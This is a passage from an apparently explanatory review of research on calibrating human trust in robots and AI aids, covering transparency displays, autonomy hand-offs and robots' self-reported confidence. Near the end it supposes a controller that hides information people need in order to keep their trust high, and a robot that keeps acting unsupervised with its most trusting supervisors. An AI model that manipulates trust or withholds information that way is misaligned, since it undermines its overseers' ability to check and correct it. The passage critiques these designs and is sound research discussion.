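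High transparency did not help participants reject wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65 per cent of these, whereas participants with the less reliable aid and the same display rejected 76 per cent. Those with the more reliable aid may have looked less closely at the display because the aid was usually right. The 65 per cent figure is fairly imprecise, because the more reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only about 12 of the 120 missions, and its recommendation was still correct on some of those.

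Transparency improved participants' decisions but had no significant effect on their reported trust, which was higher for the more reliable aid. The heat maps that Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues used to explain an AI's labels made no significant difference, so the benefit of transparency may depend on whether people can use the extra information to check the advice.

### Taking over and returning tasks

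A machine could also take work from a person when she has too much to do and return it when she has time. In a system with variable autonomy, either the person or the machine may start the transfer. The choice of tasks can depend on trust as well as workload. Warmsley and colleagues describe an earlier table-clearing robot that learned to move low-risk objects when a person's trust was low and high-risk objects when trust was high. The estimates from the grocery experiment give some reason to doubt this approach, since success on easy items didn't repair low trust there.

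A machine that takes over work when a person is overloaded needs a good estimate of their workload. If the drones took work from the supervisor every time the EEG headset in the earlier example signalled overload, about seven in ten of those changes would happen when she wasn't overloaded. Each change would also take some of her attention, and for Kirlik's pilots, setting up the autopilot often took enough effort to make switching pointless.

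A change in the machine's chances of success is another reason to adjust its autonomy. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) presents a method for detecting such changes. Before starting a task, the robot simulates it many times and records the observations the simulations predict for each moment. During the task, it scores each actual observation from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising). If the score falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position and reports its updated confidence to the supervisor, who can take control if its chances have fallen or give it more freedom if they have risen.

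Suppose the drone predicts that it will have 60 per cent of its battery left at the edge of the wood, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but has only 45 per cent. A result at least this far from the prediction has a probability of about 0.003, so the drone would reassess its chances. The probability threshold for reassessing has to be low because the drone monitors several things at once. If it checks five independent quantities against a threshold of 0.05, at least one probability will fall below the threshold in 23 per cent of checks even when nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 0.01, that happens in 5 per cent of checks.

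Conlon and colleagues tested the method with simulated and real robots, but their only test with a supervisor was a small demonstration. It shows that a person can use the reports to decide when to take over, but not that the reports improve those decisions. Letting a language model decide when to switch seems less promising. The editorial *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* describes a study in which a language model was the sole controller. The model's output could vary unpredictably, and its cloud connection caused delays.

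### Reporting the estimate

The simplest thing a machine can do with its estimate is tell its supervisor how likely it is to succeed. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 people, measuring both their behavior and their trust in the robot. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot simulated the route 100 times and rated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

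Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they abandoned the task, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. A participant who safely drives a 30-move route by hand therefore keeps 2 points, so the robot should drive instead if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. Abandoning the task also leaves 2 points, so it can be a sensible choice when neither the participant nor the robot is likely to get across.

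Teams failed significantly less often when participants saw the robot's assessment than when they saw no report, but they also abandoned more tasks. Participants' ratings of the robot's capability and reliability did not rise significantly (*p* = .06 and .25). Conlon and colleagues also measured how participants divided control by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 24 robot moves and 6 participant moves give a score of 0.6. The researchers conclude from this measure that the reports brought reliance into line with the robot's ability.

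The result supports reporting estimates even if they don't make people trust the machine more. Its main weakness is that the researchers tested the effect of reports on failures and trust without including another group, which saw reports chosen at random. Some of the benefit could have come from seeing any report at all, for instance because it made people more careful. The test on failures also counted every task separately, although each participant did several, so the result is less certain than it looks.

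*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which reports of a delivery robot's confidence slightly increased people's trust in it. The paper interprets this as a sign that people had adjusted their expectations to the robot's real ability, rather than trusting it more just because it gave a report. The small increase could also mean that people mostly ignored the reports. A better test would compare how much people rely on the robot when it reports high confidence and when it reports low confidence.

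### Objections to managing trust

Critics of transparency often object that extra information takes effort to process, which is a problem if the person already has too much to do. Akash and colleagues found that high transparency was the most likely to keep people's workload high, but in Gegoff and colleagues' study, a more transparent display reduced both workload and decision time. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their icons and graphs helped, where other studies had used text. The kind of information probably matters too. The seven thermal images in Akash's study gave people more to inspect, while the adjusted scores in Gegoff's left them less arithmetic to do. Measurement may also explain part of the conflict. Akash and colleagues inferred workload from response time, which rises when people have more to look at, even if the task feels easier.

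Requests for help can also interrupt more important work. The grocery experiment gave the team a point for each request and deducted nothing for the supervisor's time. Suppose that collecting an item keeps her from other work worth half a point, whether the robot asks or she interrupts. If the robot considers just the current item, it should then ask only when *b* is below 0.28, rather than below 0.73. If the other work is worth a full point, the robot should almost never ask. A policy that suits a supervisor with nothing else to do could therefore ask too often for one who is also supervising four drones.

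A machine can interrupt less by communicating only when it is likely to matter. Warmsley and colleagues describe an earlier system that showed its confidence only when it predicted that doing so would improve reliance. It sent fewer messages and still avoided overreliance and underreliance. Their own classifiers adapted in a riskier way in the first round. They asked for help when their confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50 per cent and fell by 5 points each time a participant ignored a request, so after six ignored requests they would ask only below 20 per cent. A supervisor who ignored a drone's requests because she was overloaded would then get fewer warnings, even though the drone was no more likely to succeed.

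A simple display can hide the complexity that should make people cautious. In the building searches, low transparency was sometimes the best way to keep trust high, including when the robot recommended light armour after a correct recommendation. But following that recommendation without further information took 2 seconds longer on average than wearing heavy armour. A controller designed only to maintain trust would have hidden the images that people needed. Akash and colleagues avoided this by basing their controller's reward on good decisions instead of trust. It showed more detail when people were likely to trust the robot too much, provided that the designer gave accuracy enough weight. However, extra detail didn't help Gegoff and colleagues' participants catch more of the reliable aid's mistakes.

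The most serious objection is that a machine that influences trust can push it in the wrong direction, for instance if it misjudges how much the person trusts it. Akash and colleagues' model treats following a recommendation as almost certain evidence of high trust, so it would classify someone as trusting even if she complied because she had no time to think. Mangalindan and colleagues found that their model's trust estimates rose with participants' own ratings, but their participants had no other work to do. Xie and colleagues conclude from their drone game that calibrating overall trust is not enough.

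The machine's estimate of its own ability can also be wrong. The grocery robot's policy is based on a success rate of 75 per cent with blocked items. Suppose that a worn gripper reduces this to 60 per cent and nobody updates the policy. An attempt that the supervisor allows is now worth only 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points, so the robot should always ask for help. Instead, it would keep trying alone with the supervisors who trusted it most, who are also the least likely to stop it. It would ask them more often only after its failures had lowered their trust.

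Better self-assessment would help. The robot could track its recent results and ask for help whenever its success rate on blocked items fell below about 71 per cent, because below that rate asking is worth more than even an uninterrupted attempt. It could also reassess itself after a surprising observation, as Conlon and colleagues' later robot does. These safeguards depend on accurate estimates, and Warmsley and colleagues cite evidence that unreliable cues can make people's trust less accurate. Designers could limit the harm by judging the machine on whether people rely on it at the right times, rather than on how much they trust it.
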